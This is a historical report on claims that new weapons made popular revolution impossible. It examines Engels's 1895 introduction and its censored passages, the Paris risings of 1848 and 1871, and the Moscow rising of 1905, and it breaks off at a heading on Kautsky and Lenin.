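# Past claims that new weapons made popular revolution impossible

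## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A popular revolution is the overthrow of a government, outside its own rules, with mass participation, armed or unarmed. The government nearly always has an army, and its opponents have poorer weapons or none. Many governments have still fallen this way, including those in Paris in July 1830 and February 1848, in Petrograd in 1917, in Manila in 1986 after four days, and in Cairo in 2011 after eighteen. An army that shoots can usually clear a square or a barricade, so these defeats need explaining.

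Popular revolutions can succeed partly because rulers depend on soldiers and police, who may stall, go home or change sides instead of obeying orders. Since the late nineteenth century, however, a line of writers has argued that some new weapon had permanently ended the people's chance of overthrowing a government. This report calls that argument the impossibility claim.

Friedrich Engels judged in 1895, in the *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, that barricade fighting had become largely outdated. The British writer Katharine Chorley argued in 1943 that an army's conduct generally decides whether a revolution succeeds. George Orwell linked tyranny to expensive weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb* in October 1945. The political theorist Hannah Arendt countered in *On Violence* (1969) that weapons serve a government only while people obey it. The newest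 version of the claim concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "revolution" a weaker sense, the overthrow of a government outside the constitution, and a stronger one, which also requires a fundamentally different type of government. The weaker sense is enough for a question about weapons, since a machine gun is as useful for keeping a ruler in power as for preserving a system of government. A popular revolution also requires mass participation, which excludes coups, in which the officers seizing power already have the army's weapons.

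Scholars who count revolutions usually include failed attempts. In an interview (Laczó, *Mark R. Beissinger*, 2022), the Princeton political scientist Mark Beissinger defines a revolution as "a mass siege of an established government by its own population" that aims to change the regime and bring substantive political or social change. Because a siege can fail, his figures include uprisings that governments crushed.

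Insurrection is a narrower term, meaning an armed rising that tries to take a city or a state by force. Guerrilla war is fought by small mobile units that avoid open battle and depend on help from the population. People can attempt a popular revolution in either of these ways, or by filling a square without guns.

The weapons gap is the difference between the arms a government holds and those its people can obtain. Rebels smuggle, capture and receive arms, so the gap may be far wider on the first day of an uprising than a year later.

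Enforcers are the soldiers, police and other people who use force on a government's orders. An intact army is one whose command works and whose units obey orders to use force. Defection here means any refusal of orders, desertion or change of side by enforcers. Tófalvi (2013), in *Military Disloyalty and Regime Change*, distinguishes three degrees of disloyalty. Noncompliance, the mildest, is when an officer declines to carry out an order or pass it on. Defection, in Tófalvi's narrower sense, means active sabotage of orders and includes desertion. Sedition, the most extreme, is an attempt to bring down the government, usually by violence. Each can be private or public, which makes a large difference in practice. The damage a soldier does by disobeying quietly is limited by how hard he is to replace, whereas a commander who disobeys in public may show the crowd that it is safe from the troops.

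### Three arguments that writers run together

The weapons-gap argument holds that rebels can no longer beat the army in combat. It assumes that a revolution must at some point do so, that weapons largely decide combat, and that governments are now too well armed for rebels to match. Some evidence supports it. Beissinger told Laczó that armed insurrections in capital cities had a very low success rate as states' firepower grew over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In the Democracy Paradox podcast episode *Mark Beissinger on Contemporary Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022), he said that about one in five armed revolutions in cities before the late twentieth century succeeded.

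He explains it by what he calls the proximity dilemma. A capital holds both the offices that revolutionaries want to capture and the government's strongest forces, so rebels become more exposed as they get closer to power. This explanation depends as much on where force is concentrated as on how good the weapons are, and a one-in-five chance is low but does not make revolution impossible. Anyone attributing the low figure to new weapons would also need to know the rate before they arrived.

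The intact-army argument is that no revolution succeeds while the army stays intact. It is about whether soldiers obey, so it could be true even if weapons had never changed. If soldiers and citizens alike still carried the muskets of 1789, a regiment that fired on command would still beat a crowd, because it would have training, reserves and a single commander. The same regiment would be useless to its king if it refused to fire. In Petrograd in 1917, the garrison went over to the crowds regiment by regiment, and the government lost its soldiers even though their rifles were as good as they had been a week earlier.

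So the intact-army argument cannot show by itself that revolution has become harder, because it applied equally to armies with muskets and armies with tanks. To conclude that revolution is now impossible, one must also assume either that armies obey more reliably than they once did or that governments no longer need as much obedience. People who worry about autonomous weapons argue the second.

Orwell's cost argument is about who can get hold of the dominant weapon of an age. He expected despotism when that weapon was expensive or hard to make, and thought the common people had a chance when it was cheap and simple. The theory applies to whole periods and allows for reversal, since a cheap new weapon would improve the people's chances again.

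The cost argument and the weapons-gap argument can classify the same weapon differently. Engels put the magazine rifle among the changes that favoured the military, while Orwell listed rifles among the "inherently democratic" weapons. These views need not contradict each other. Engels was comparing a garrison with civilians in a city street, who had hunting guns and could not make the right cartridges. Orwell was thinking of Boers and Moroccans, who could buy or smuggle rifles and use them to fight for independence.

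Writers switch between these arguments without saying so. Within a few pages, Engels wrote that insurgents had won up to 1848 because troops wavered, and then that they would seldom win again, partly because guns had improved. Both explanations may be right, but evidence that troops still waver would count against his forecast without showing that he was wrong about guns.

### What would count against each

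The weapons-gap argument can be tested by looking for revolutions that succeeded after the weapon spread. The government concerned must have had the weapon in quantity, since the fall of a regime without aircraft, for example, is not evidence about bombing. Any such success refutes the claim that revolution had become impossible, but where the argument went wrong depends on how the government fell. If rebels beat an army that was using the weapon, the argument was wrong about fighting. If the government fell without a serious fight, the rebels might still have been unable to win one, and the argument was wrong to assume that they had to.

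A defender can weaken the claim from "impossible" to "much harder". This is a reasonable position, perhaps the best one available, but a few famous rebel victories are no longer enough to refute it. Testing it requires comparing the success rates of similar uprisings before and after the weapon arrived.

A revolution would disprove the intact-army argument if it succeeded even though commanders ordered the army to use force and the army obeyed and fought at full strength. Cases in which nobody gave the order do not count. In July 1789, Louis XVI had Swiss and German regiments within reach of Paris, many of them probably reliable, but he did not send them in. His fall shows that a king can lose without using his army.

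How much a counterexample would refute depends on how the claim is worded. Barany (2013), in *Explaining Military Responses to Revolutions*, collects several versions. Lenin wrote that a revolution of the masses needs help from a portion of the old regime's armed forces. The sociologist Stanislaw Andrzejewski wrote in 1954 that no revolt can succeed while the government keeps its forces' loyalty. Barany first writes that revolutions "can seldom succeed" without the support of the regime's coercive apparatus, then that the army's backing, or at the very least its neutrality, is a necessary condition. Only the first of his wordings allows exceptions. Degaut (2017), in *Out of the Barracks*, makes a stronger claim, that military backing is the necessary condition of a democratic revolution. If such a revolution succeeded while the entire army stayed in its barracks, it would refute Degaut's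 claim but not Barany's. The softest version is in *Armies and Revolutions* (1944), The Spectator's review of Chorley's book, which reports her thesis as being that the position of the armed forces "generally" decides the outcome.

Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, proposes dropping necessary conditions and treating the causes of revolution as probabilistic. A single successful revolution against a loyal army would then lower confidence in the rule without refuting it. This is probably the fairer way to read most of these authors, though it removes the precision that made their claims worth testing.

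Free peoples in ages of expensive weapons, or despotism in ages of cheap ones, would count against the cost argument. Orwell conceded that exceptions could be found and offered his rule only as generally true, so refuting it would require exceptions that were common or included the largest cases. The test also requires deciding which weapon was dominant before looking at who governed. Otherwise one could make every case fit the rule by calling the tank dominant wherever there was tyranny and the rifle dominant everywhere else.

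### Two traps

The intact-army argument can easily become circular in a similar way. A beaten army always looks broken, because its officers have fled, its men have gone home, and historians have memoirs by people explaining why they stopped fighting. If defeat proves that an army was no longer intact, then no intact army can ever lose, and no defeat could disprove the argument. Diana Russell, whose 1974 comparison of rebellions is one of the main studies of the question, concluded that rebellions fail when the armed forces hold together and the regime uses them effectively. The word "effectively" creates the same problem, because any government that lost can be said to have used its forces badly.

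Researchers can avoid this problem by judging the army's loyalty on evidence from before the outcome, such as orders that units refused, regiments that commanders kept in barracks because they did not trust them, and dated desertions. The dates matter because losing can itself lead soldiers to desert. Desertions after a string of defeats do not show that disloyalty caused those defeats, since the rebels may have outfought the army. Researchers also have to check whether armies that won had just as many desertions. Good evidence of this kind is scarce. Tófalvi notes that measuring the degree of disloyalty in each case would require sources that are rarely available for military organisations, and so puts all degrees into a single category for statistical tests. Quiet noncompliance must be the hardest kind of disloyalty to document, since the people involved had good reason to hide it.

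Another method is to use a feature of the army that anyone could have known in advance. Barany uses conscription, reasoning that drafted soldiers resemble the population and will be slower to shoot at it. He finds that risings against conscript armies tended to succeed, and lists Serbia and Montenegro in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine, Lebanon and Kyrgyzstan (all of which he dates to 2005), and Tunisia and Egypt in 2011. He finds that those against professional armies failed, in Burma in 2007, Zimbabwe in 2008, Iran in 2009 and Bahrain in 2011. This method avoids circular reasoning, but the sorting is rough, since Iran also drafts its young men. The list also leaves out Syria, which had conscription and where most of the armed forces stood by the government after the rising of 2011.

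Another mistake is to count successful revolutions and overlook the risings that governments crushed, which are less well known. Beck's *Revolutions Against the State* criticizes scholarship that studied only social revolutions, which transform a society as well as its government, because it left out failed attempts. Anyone who relies on a list of successful revolutions will wrongly conclude that weapons never stopped one, since the list excludes the failures.

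There are two good remedies, and they suit different questions. Beissinger's dataset covers 345 revolutionary episodes, including failures, so it can be used to calculate success rates. Russell's *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* compares seven successful rebellions, among them Mexico in 1911, China in 1949 and Cuba in 1959, with seven failures, in Austria, Burma, Colombia, Cuba, Honduras, Italy and Spain. This design can show whether armies behaved differently in the two groups, but not how often rebellions succeed, because Russell chose equal numbers of successes and failures.

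If the intact-army argument is a strict rule, only a successful rising can disprove it, so a complete list of successes would be enough to test it. Failed risings are still needed to show that the rule is useful. If armies had split just as often in those, knowing that an army had split would be little help in predicting who would win.

People who expect the army to shoot may stay at home, so even a full list of attempted risings omits those that fear prevented. German socialists who took Engels's advice to keep off the barricades, for example, would have left no defeat to record. The success rate among actual risings may overstate the people's chances, because many of those risings began when the army's loyalty already looked doubtful.

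The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. Beissinger points out that attempts at regime change frequently fail and that the same society may see several. Russia's failed rising in 1905 and successful one in 1917 can be counted as one success in two attempts or as a single revolution that took twelve years. The end date of the count matters too. Beissinger told Laczó in 2022 that revolutionary episodes were still growing more frequent, but that the share that succeeded had dropped in recent years.

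## Engels in 1895 on barricades and the magazine rifle

Early in 1895 the German Social Democratic Party decided to reprint Karl Marx's 1850 articles on the French revolution of 1848. Marx had died in 1883, and his friend and co-author Friedrich Engels, then seventy-four and living in London, looked after the rights. In his *Letter to Richard Fischer, February 2, 1895*, Engels complained that the party had told him of its plans only at the last moment. In his *Letter to Richard Fischer, February 12, 1895*, he agreed to an edition of up to 3,000 copies and promised to start on an introduction at once. He finished it on 6 March, and a few pages of it became the best-known early version of the claim that new weapons had made popular revolution impossible.

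Engels served in the Prussian artillery as a young man and fought in the insurgent army of Baden and the Palatinate in 1849. Paul Blackledge's essay *War and Revolution* (2018) recounts that when Engels anonymously published a pamphlet on strategy in 1859, officers in Berlin and Vienna thought a Prussian general had written it.

### Why barricades won, and why they stopped winning

Engels began with the general rule that rebels in a city almost never beat soldiers the way one army beats another, and seldom expected to. They tried to make the troops waver, and they won if that happened or if the officers panicked. If the troops held firm, the army won even when outnumbered, because it had better equipment and training, artillery, engineers and a single command. Rebels could build and hold one barricade well, but they could rarely coordinate the defence of a whole district and could not mass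 their forces at the decisive point. Most therefore waited behind their barricades and advanced only into positions that the soldiers had already left.

When insurgents won in Paris in July 1830 and February 1848, Engels wrote, a civic guard of part-time citizen militia stood between them and the army. The guard either joined the rising or hesitated, and its hesitation spread to the troops. It also gave the rebels weapons. In Berlin in March 1848, the people won partly because fresh fighters joined them overnight, the soldiers were tired and badly fed, and the command was paralysed. In every victory, he concluded, the troops had failed to respond, or their commanders had lost the power to decide or were prevented from acting.

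This conclusion covers two kinds of failure. Soldiers may defect by refusing to fire, or a commander may be prevented from using an army that is still intact. Berlin is mostly a case of the second. The troops there spent the night of 18 March clearing barricades with some success, and the next day King Frederick William IV ordered them out of the city. Paris in 1830 fits the first kind better, since two regiments of the line went over to the crowd on the third day. Engels was careless about the militia, though, because Charles X had dissolved the Paris National Guard in 1827. The guardsmen of July 1830 were private citizens who had kept their muskets and uniforms.

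The defeats Engels described were Paris in June 1848, Vienna in October 1848 and Dresden in May 1849. The insurgents fought with great courage but lost as soon as commanders ignored political considerations and acted on purely military grounds, with soldiers who stayed reliable. He inferred that even in its best years the barricade had affected soldiers' morale more than their movements, and that a rising succeeded if the barricade stood long enough to shake that morale.

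Engels wrote that by 1849 the barricade had lost its old effect. The middle classes had sided with the governments and were cheering the troops, and soldiers now saw the people behind a barricade as looters and rebels rather than as "the people". Officers had also learned to go round barricades through gardens, yards and houses instead of marching straight up the street. Engels claimed, without giving a count, that with a little skill this worked nine times out of ten.

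Most of the soldiers who took the barricades of 1848 and 1849 still carried muzzle-loading muskets, although some of the Prussian infantry at Dresden already had a breech-loader, the needle gun. Blackledge quotes Engels writing soon after those defeats that they had shown the invincibility of a popular insurrection in a large town to be a delusion, and that the army was again the decisive power in the state. He had reached his pessimistic view more than thirty years before the magazine rifle, which only confirmed it.

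Engels also overstated the success of barricades before 1848 when he said that street fighting with them had decided the issue everywhere. Governments crushed barricade risings in Paris in 1832, 1834 and 1839. The insurgents of those years faced the same kind of musket as the victors of 1830, so insurgents already had poor odds against an army that would fight before weapons improved.

### What had changed since 1848

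Engels went on to list the developments of the following half-century, which he thought had all favoured the army.

| | In 1848 | In 1895 |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry weapon | Smooth-bore muzzle-loader | Magazine rifle with four times the range, ten times the accuracy and ten times the rate of fire |
| Artillery | Round shot and grapeshot, fairly ineffective | Percussion shells, one of which could demolish the best barricade |
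| Breaking through walls | Pickaxe | Dynamite cartridge |
| Troops available | Smaller garrisons | Garrisons that had outgrown their cities, and that railways could more than double in 24 hours and turn into huge armies in 48 |
| Rebels' ammunition | Home-made from powder and lead | Factory-made cartridges, different for each gun |
| Streets | Old quarters | New quarters with long, straight, broad streets |
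| Middle classes | Largely sympathetic to the rising | Divided, with many on the government's side |

Several of these changes mattered more in combination. A rifle's long range was of little use in a crooked lane, where nobody could see more than fifty metres, but it helped a great deal on a straight avenue. Officers in 1849 were already breaking through the walls between houses to get behind barricades, and dynamite made this faster. The railway may have done the insurgents the most damage, because Engels thought they needed time to unsettle the soldiers facing them. A government that could bring in new regiments by the next morning could replace a wavering garrison with men who had never spoken to the crowd.

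Engels's point about cartridges concerns supply rather than how well a gun shoots. Many workers had by then done military service, so a rising would have had trained men but little to arm them with. The police might even have disabled the hunting guns in the shops by having part of the lock removed. A regiment that joined the rebels would end the shortage, because it would bring its own cartridges.

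The last row of the table concerns popular support, not weapons. Engels thought that a rising with which every section of the people sympathised was "hardly likely to recur", because in a struggle between workers and employers the middle classes would never support the workers as they had in February 1848. The rebels would then have fewer allies, and soldiers would have less reason to hesitate. Engels was writing about a socialist revolution by the working class, so this part of his argument does not apply to a rising against a ruler whom shopkeepers, students and workers all want to remove.

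Engels used Berlin as his example of the new streets, and wrote that a revolutionary would have to be mad to choose its new working-class districts for a barricade fight. Paris is the more famous case. Georges-Eugène Haussmann, who ran the city as Napoleon III's prefect from 1853 to 1870, drove boulevards through its crowded old centre. Engels had written in *The Housing Question* in 1872 that one aim of this work was to make barricade fighting harder, and Haussmann boasted in his memoirs that the Boulevard de Sébastopol had torn open the district of riots and barricades. Haussmann also wanted to move traffic, improve sanitation and raise property values, and historians still disagree about how much each motive mattered.

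Whatever their purpose, the new boulevards did not stop Parisians from building barricades. In May 1871 they built them across both new and old streets. The army got round many of them through side streets and houses, much as troops had done in 1849. Broad streets also gave the defenders' cannon a clear line of fire, so the new layout helped whichever side had more guns and better-disciplined crews, usually the government.

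### What Engels still expected

Engels thought popular revolution was still possible, although the table alone could suggest otherwise. In the next paragraph he wrote that street fighting would certainly still play a role. But conditions had become far worse for civilians, so they could win only if other factors made up for the disadvantage. He therefore expected street fighting to occur less often at the start of a great revolution than in its later stages, and to require larger forces. He thought these forces might then prefer open attack to waiting behind barricades.

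Engels never said what the other factors were. The most likely one is disloyalty in the army, given how he explained every earlier victory. His examples of open attack support this reading. Besides the French Revolution, he cited two days in Paris in 1870. On 4 September, crowds ended Napoleon III's empire almost without a fight, two days after the emperor and an army had surrendered to the Prussians at Sedan. On 31 October, insurgents seized the city hall and lost it again within a day. Neither event suggests that a determined crowd could beat an intact army with modern rifles.

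The second limit on his claim was the party's size. The Social Democrats had won 102,000 votes in 1871 and 1,787,000 at the most recent election, which Engels called more than a quarter of the total (the official returns gave about 23 percent). He thought a massacre like that of Paris in 1871 could set the party back for years, but that all the magazine rifles of Europe and America could not shoot millions of people out of existence. He therefore advised the party to grow within the law and refuse to be provoked. He expected that the government would eventually have to break its own constitution to stop the socialists.

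The third limit was conscription. Blackledge traces this idea to 1865, when Engels supported universal military service because it put arms in workers' hands. In *Anti-Dühring*, written in the 1870s, Engels predicted that competition between states would force them to train whole populations to fight, until the people acquired a will of their own and the military machine stopped working. In 1891, in *Socialism in Germany*, an article first written for French readers, he pointed out that Germans could not vote until they were twenty-five but became soldiers at twenty, and that the party recruited mainly among the young. He estimated that one soldier in five was already a socialist, that one in three would be within a few years, and that socialists would make up most of the army by 1900.

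Engels ended his 1895 introduction by repeating the idea as a joke about ancient Rome. He described the early Christians as a "party of overthrow" that had spread through the empire and its legions, where soldiers ordered to attend pagan ceremonies stuck crosses on their helmets in protest. The emperor Diocletian banned the party's meetings and in 303 began a great persecution. Engels wrote that it was so effective that seventeen years later the army was overwhelmingly Christian. As if by mistake, he called Diocletian's decree an anti-socialist law, which made the comparison with the socialists explicit.

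Engels was wrong about when the German army would become mostly socialist. The army preferred recruits from the countryside, where the Social Democrats were weak, and kept socialist literature out of its barracks. In August 1914 its conscripts marched when ordered. Sailors and soldiers across Germany did refuse orders in November 1918, and the monarchy fell within days, but by then they had been through four years of war and faced certain defeat. The peacetime conscription of socialists had little to do with their refusal.

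Engels's claim about weapons depended on soldiers obeying orders, and he expected them to stop doing so within about ten years. If most of the men holding the magazine rifles were socialists, each improvement in the rifle would strengthen the revolution.

### How the party cut the text

Readers in 1895 did not see all of this. In December 1894 the German government had introduced a bill against subversion, and the Reichstag was debating it while Engels wrote. According to the editors' notes to his *Introduction to Class Struggles in France* in the Collected Works, the debate led the party executive to ask him urgently to soften passages it considered too revolutionary. On 8 March he wrote to Fischer, criticising the leaders' irresolution and their wish to stay strictly within the law, but he agreed to leave out several passages and reword others. The manuscript and the corrected proofs survive,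 so editors could restore the original.

The notes mark omissions in five places. An older English translation, which appears online under the title of Marx's *The Class Struggles in France*, has square brackets around seven passages. The English translation of 1922, *The Revolutionary Act*, follows the text as the party printed it and lacks all seven. Put side by side, the versions give this list of what went:

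- the sentence calling the barricade's effect on the troops the main point to remember when judging future street fights;
- the entire paragraph on the future of street fighting, including "Certainly not" and the preference for open attack;
- the words "body and soul", about how the masses must be committed to a revolution;
- a remark that socialists everywhere had pushed unprepared attacks into the background;
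- the advice not to waste the party's growing "shock force" in skirmishes but to keep it intact for the decisive day;
- the warning that after a massacre this force might be missing at the critical moment, next to which "decisive combat" became "decision";
- the reminder that Bismarck had broken a constitutional contract in 1866, with the threat that if the government now did the same, the Social Democrats would be free to act as they pleased.

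The party left much of Engels's text in the 1895 edition, including his statements that risings won when troops failed to respond and that foreign socialists had not given up their right to revolution, and his passage about Christians in Diocletian's legions. It mainly cut passages where Engels looked ahead to a fight, so his advice to avoid street battles no longer seemed temporary. In the full text the party was saving its strength for a decisive day, while in the printed version it simply grew until it overwhelmed the system of government.

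Engels at first accepted the cuts, though he grumbled. In his *Letter to Karl Kautsky, March 25, 1895*, he told Kautsky, who edited the party's theoretical journal *Die Neue Zeit*, that the text had suffered somewhat from the anxieties of friends in Berlin, which he had had to take into account in the circumstances. Five days later *Vorwärts*, the party's main newspaper, ran a leading article under a title meaning "How revolutions are made today". It strung together the most peaceable passages of the introduction, and Engels had not been consulted. He was furious. On 1 April he complained to Kautsky, in the letter published as *Engels To Kautsky*, that the paper had made him look like a "peaceful worshipper of legality at any price". He hoped that the version in *Die Neue Zeit* would correct the impression, but according to the notes to his *Letter to Karl Kautsky, April 1, 1895*, that version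 had the same cuts.

Engels explained himself most clearly in another letter that week, to his French comrade Paul Lafargue (*Marx-Engels Correspondence 1895*). He wrote that Wilhelm Liebknecht, the editor of *Vorwärts*, had taken everything from the introduction that could support peace at any price. Engels was recommending these tactics only for "the Germany of today", and even there with an important proviso. Socialists in France, Belgium, Italy and Austria could not follow them in full, and in Germany they might no longer apply tomorrow. The Reichstag voted the bill down in May and Engels died in August, but the party still did not print the missing passages.

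### The quarrel over its meaning

Reformists soon used the introduction to support their position. In 1899 Eduard Bernstein, a friend of Engels who had come to think that socialism could arrive through gradual reform, cited it in the preface to his main book. He relied on Engels's statements that the time of surprise attacks by small minorities was past and that the party did far better by legal means than by illegal ones. Both statements are in the uncut version, so Bernstein's reading did not depend on the omissions. But Bernstein left out that Engels favored patience because he wanted a larger force for a confrontation that he thought the government would start.

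Kautsky, who opposed Bernstein, used the introduction differently, drawing on it in 1910 to recommend a "strategy of attrition", in which the party would build its strength in elections and unions and avoid a premature battle. The socialist website Left Voice argues that this postponed revolution indefinitely and that Engels had meant practically the opposite of what the party printed. It dates the first publication of the full text to 1930. Lenin therefore did not have the full text when he answered the argument about barricades after the Moscow rising of 1905, nor did Rosa Luxemburg when she reread it during the German revolution of 1918.

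Engels's letters of April 1895 show that the revolutionaries were right that he had not renounced force. But Left Voice overstates the cuts when it claims that only the sentence about obsolete street fighting survived of his thoughts on physical combat. His whole analysis of wavering troops and his list of weapons also survived. Left Voice also blames Liebknecht for cutting the text. Liebknecht was responsible for the selection in *Vorwärts*, but Engels himself made the earlier cuts at the executive's request.

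Engels kept his view of weapons in the restored paragraph, repeating that conditions had become far more unfavourable for civilian fighters since 1848. Both camps could accept that judgment, which Arendt would reject in 1969, and still disagree about whether the party should prepare for a fight. Their dispute was about how long socialists should wait and what they were waiting for.

### What decided June 1848 and the Commune

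Two pairs of risings in Paris can be used to check Engels's military history, because in each pair one rising succeeded and another failed within months, with hardly any change in weapons.

In February 1848 King Louis-Philippe lost his throne in three days. In June, when the new republic closed the workshops it had set up for the unemployed, workers in the eastern districts built barricades and fought for four days before the army crushed them. Both sides had the same muskets as in February, and the army had cannon both times, so new weapons cannot explain the difference.

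Tactics explain some of the difference between February and June 1848. In February the commanders had scattered their men in small detachments, which crowds could surround and talk to. In June General Eugène Cavaignac, the minister of war, let the barricades go up while he collected his forces, and then attacked in strong columns with artillery. Contemporaries accused him of allowing the rising to spread, and several generals died in the fighting. But his method kept soldiers away from the crowd until they were under fire, when they were less likely to make friends with it. National Guards from the provinces also came to help him, some by train, so railways were being used against insurgents well before the period in which Engels placed this change.

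The loyalty of his men mattered more. Much of the National Guard, which had deserted the king in February, turned out against the insurgents or stayed at home. The Mobile Guard, a force of young Parisians recruited by the republic only that spring, did some of the hardest fighting for the government. In the articles that Engels was introducing, Marx had explained their conduct by saying that they came mostly from the *lumpenproletariat*, the criminal and casual poor. The sociologist Mark Traugott tested this in *Armies of the Poor* (1985) by comparing the guards' enlistment records with the records of people arrested after the rising. The two groups came from much the same trades, and the guards were mainly younger. Traugott attributed the guards' loyalty to how the government had organised them. They lived in barracks, away from their neighbourhoods, and formed attachments to their units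 and officers.

This supports Engels's view that loyalty was important but undermines his explanation of it. He thought soldiers held firm in 1849 because the middle classes had changed sides, and that working-class conscripts would eventually bring the army over to socialism. If Traugott is right, a few months in barracks could turn young workers from the same streets as the rebels into reliable troops.

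Traugott's later book, *The Insurgent Barricade* (2010), is closer to Engels. He surveyed barricades across Europe over three centuries and found that, besides giving cover, they brought neighbours together, showed people which side others were on and put insurgents within speaking distance of soldiers. The military historian Jonathan House looked at the same events from the government's side in *Controlling Paris* (2014). He argues that an army of the period had little advantage over rebels except discipline and organisation, which could break down quickly under an unpopular regime. But French police and troops still prevented a change of regime far more often than they failed to. House's account therefore corrects Engels's picture of an age when barricades usually won, but supports his view that they won when the soldiers' discipline broke down.

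The Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the city from March to May 1871, is a sharper contrast because its defenders were so well armed. The state had equipped the Paris National Guard to resist the Prussian siege, and the guard had rifles and hundreds of cannon. On 18 March Adolphe Thiers, the head of the French government, sent soldiers to take the cannon on the hill of Montmartre. A crowd gathered, the soldiers refused to fire on it, and Thiers withdrew his army to Versailles, leaving the capital to the Communards after very little fighting.

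Over the next two months the government rebuilt that army to about 130,000 men, many of them prisoners whom the Germans released for the purpose. Robert Tombs, in *The War against Paris, 1871* (1981), describes how its commanders worked on morale by keeping the troops in camps apart from civilians, improving their food, removing units they distrusted and avoiding risky assaults. The army entered Paris on 21 May through an unguarded gate and took a week to cross it. Fewer than 900 government soldiers died in the whole campaign. Estimates of the Parisian dead range from about 6,000 to more than 20,000, and the army shot many of them after they surrendered.

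Engels attributed this defeat to a lack of support from the rest of France and to an exhausting quarrel within the Commune between two factions, neither of which knew what to do. He did not blame weapons. Both of his explanations are reasonable. The government's numbers and artillery also mattered once the fighting began, as did poor coordination among the defenders, many of whom went home to protect their own districts. But Thiers had also had artillery on 18 March, and it was of no use to him when the infantry would not obey.

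In both years, then, the rising succeeded when the government could not rely on its troops or militia, and failed when the government had a force that would fight. Tactics affected how heavy the losses were, and helped keep soldiers obedient by separating them from citizens. This does not show that the magazine rifle was harmless to rebels, because no large urban insurrection in Europe had yet faced the small-calibre version when Engels wrote. European armies had begun to adopt it only in 1886.

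## The Russian risings of 1905 and 1917

Moscow in December 1905 was the first big test of Engels's forecast. Workers built barricades against an army with magazine rifles, machine guns and modern artillery, and the army crushed them in nine days. In February 1917 a largely unarmed crowd in Petrograd, the wartime name for St Petersburg, brought down the same monarchy in five. Russian infantry carried the same five-round rifle in both years, a model of 1891, and the army had far more machine guns in 1917 than in 1905. The rebels therefore won when the weapons gap was wider. (Dates here follow the old Russian calendar, thirteen days behind the Western one.)

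### Moscow in December 1905

In October 1905 a general strike forced Tsar Nicholas II, who had just lost a war with Japan, to promise civil liberties and an elected legislature. Many soldiers took the promise to mean that their officers' authority no longer held. The historian John Bushnell, in *Mutiny amid Repression* (1985), counts fifteen mutinies in late October, forty-four in the first half of November and eighty-six in the second half. The mutineers typically handed in demands about their service and then stayed in their barracks.

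The wave of mutinies reached Moscow on 25 November. Two days later some military engineers offered to seize the arsenal and begin a rising, but the socialists who led the Moscow Soviet, a new council of workers' deputies, told them to wait. On 2 December the Rostov Grenadier regiment threw out its officers and elected a committee, and no regimental commander in the city would guarantee that his men would act against it. The mutiny nevertheless collapsed within two days. Civilians poured into the barracks to cheer, and workers' squads asked for weapons, which made the soldiers nervous and then hostile. The soldiers had also heard that reforms were coming and that men who had served their time would go home once the mutiny ended. On 4 December they arrested their committee, asking why it wanted them to "go openly against the Tsar".

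The socialist parties missed the warning. On 6 December the Soviet called a general strike for the next day, intending it to grow into an armed rising. Its leaders planned no attack at first because they expected the garrison to join them. About 100,000 people stopped work on the first day and 150,000 on the second.

Few of them could fight. Leon Trotsky's *1905* gives figures of 700 to 800 men in the parties' armed squads, about 500 armed railwaymen and about 400 printers and shop assistants. Trotsky, who had helped to lead the St Petersburg Soviet, was in prison by then and was not an eyewitness. Admiral Fyodor Dubasov, the governor-general, said that he could rely on only 5,000 of the garrison's 15,000 men. Bushnell thinks the garrison had already shrunk to perhaps 5,000 infantry and 2,600 others, because the army was sending reservists home. There were also 1,800 armed police. The garrison's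 commander reported that he had only 1,850 infantry for both guard duty and the streets.

Soldiers and civilians in Moscow first exchanged shots on 9 December 1905, and the next day Governor-General Dubasov began clearing the centre with artillery. The rebels' tactics differed from those of 1848. Socialists used posters to tell them to work in groups of three or four, fire from courtyards with a second exit and stay out of fortified buildings, which the guns would destroy. The barricades were there to hold up cavalry. Nobody defended them, and people rebuilt them as soon as the troops had gone.

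The factory district of Presnya held out longest. Its fighters, about 200 in all, shared some eighty rifles and Mauser pistols. By then the Semenovsky Guards had arrived from St Petersburg on a railway that the strikers had failed to shut down. Workers from Tver broke the track on 16 December, a day too late. On 17 December the army shelled Presnya from soon after six in the morning until four in the afternoon, with an hour's pause, firing up to seven rounds a minute. Most of the fighters escaped among the refugees, and by the next morning the barricades were gone.

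Bushnell gives the civilian losses in the city as about 700 dead and 2,000 wounded, against 10 dead and 54 wounded among the troops. Trotsky estimated about 1,000 civilian dead and several hundred casualties among the troops, though officials admitted to only "several tens" in their report. On Bushnell's figures, about seventy civilians died for every soldier killed. A ratio like that is what one would expect from Engels's list of new weapons, but much of the killing was shellfire into houses and unarmed crowds, so the ratio is weak evidence of how well the fighters fought.

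### Why the garrison obeyed after all

The guards did not attack until 17 December, when the parties had already decided to give up, so their arrival is a weaker example of what Engels feared from railways than it first appears. Bushnell argues that the local garrison had settled the outcome before they arrived. Trotsky gives them more weight, because from the 15th the news that they were coming encouraged the government's supporters and discouraged the workers. Even so, the soldiers who contained the rising in its first week came from a garrison that had been falling apart a few days earlier.

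The soldiers obeyed partly because their officers managed them well. The officers locked doubtful regiments in barracks and built mixed companies of picked men around the one infantry regiment they fully trusted, the Astrakhan Grenadiers. They also handed out money and vodka, and spread rumours that civilians were attacking soldiers. But Bushnell puts most weight on two other causes. The soldiers turned against the crowd once they took casualties in the fighting, and the government's arrests and executions persuaded them that it would stay in power and punish mutineers.

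His best evidence for the second cause comes from Piatigorsk, a town in the Caucasus that strikes had cut off from the railway and telegraph. A reserve battalion there had mutinied in November, and for most of December it ran its own affairs and helped neither side. On 24 December newspapers arrived reporting that the government was winning everywhere. Two days later, the same soldiers were voluntarily confiscating weapons from civilians.

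In Rostov-on-Don, the fighting itself changed how the troops behaved. On 13 December, infantry guarding the railway station stood among the workers and disobeyed an order to fire. Workers then inflicted a few casualties on the garrison with bullets and bombs, and within days the secret police reported that the troops were enraged against the revolutionaries. On 20 December the troops shelled and stormed the station.

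The government needed few soldiers to win these battles. In Nizhny Novgorod the governor could spare only about 100 Cossacks, but with artillery support they broke up the workers' barricades. Modern weapons had reduced the number of obedient soldiers a governor needed, although they had not made Russian soldiers more obedient. The evidence from Moscow supports this claim better than the stronger one usually made about the weapons gap.

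### What Kautsky and Lenin concluded

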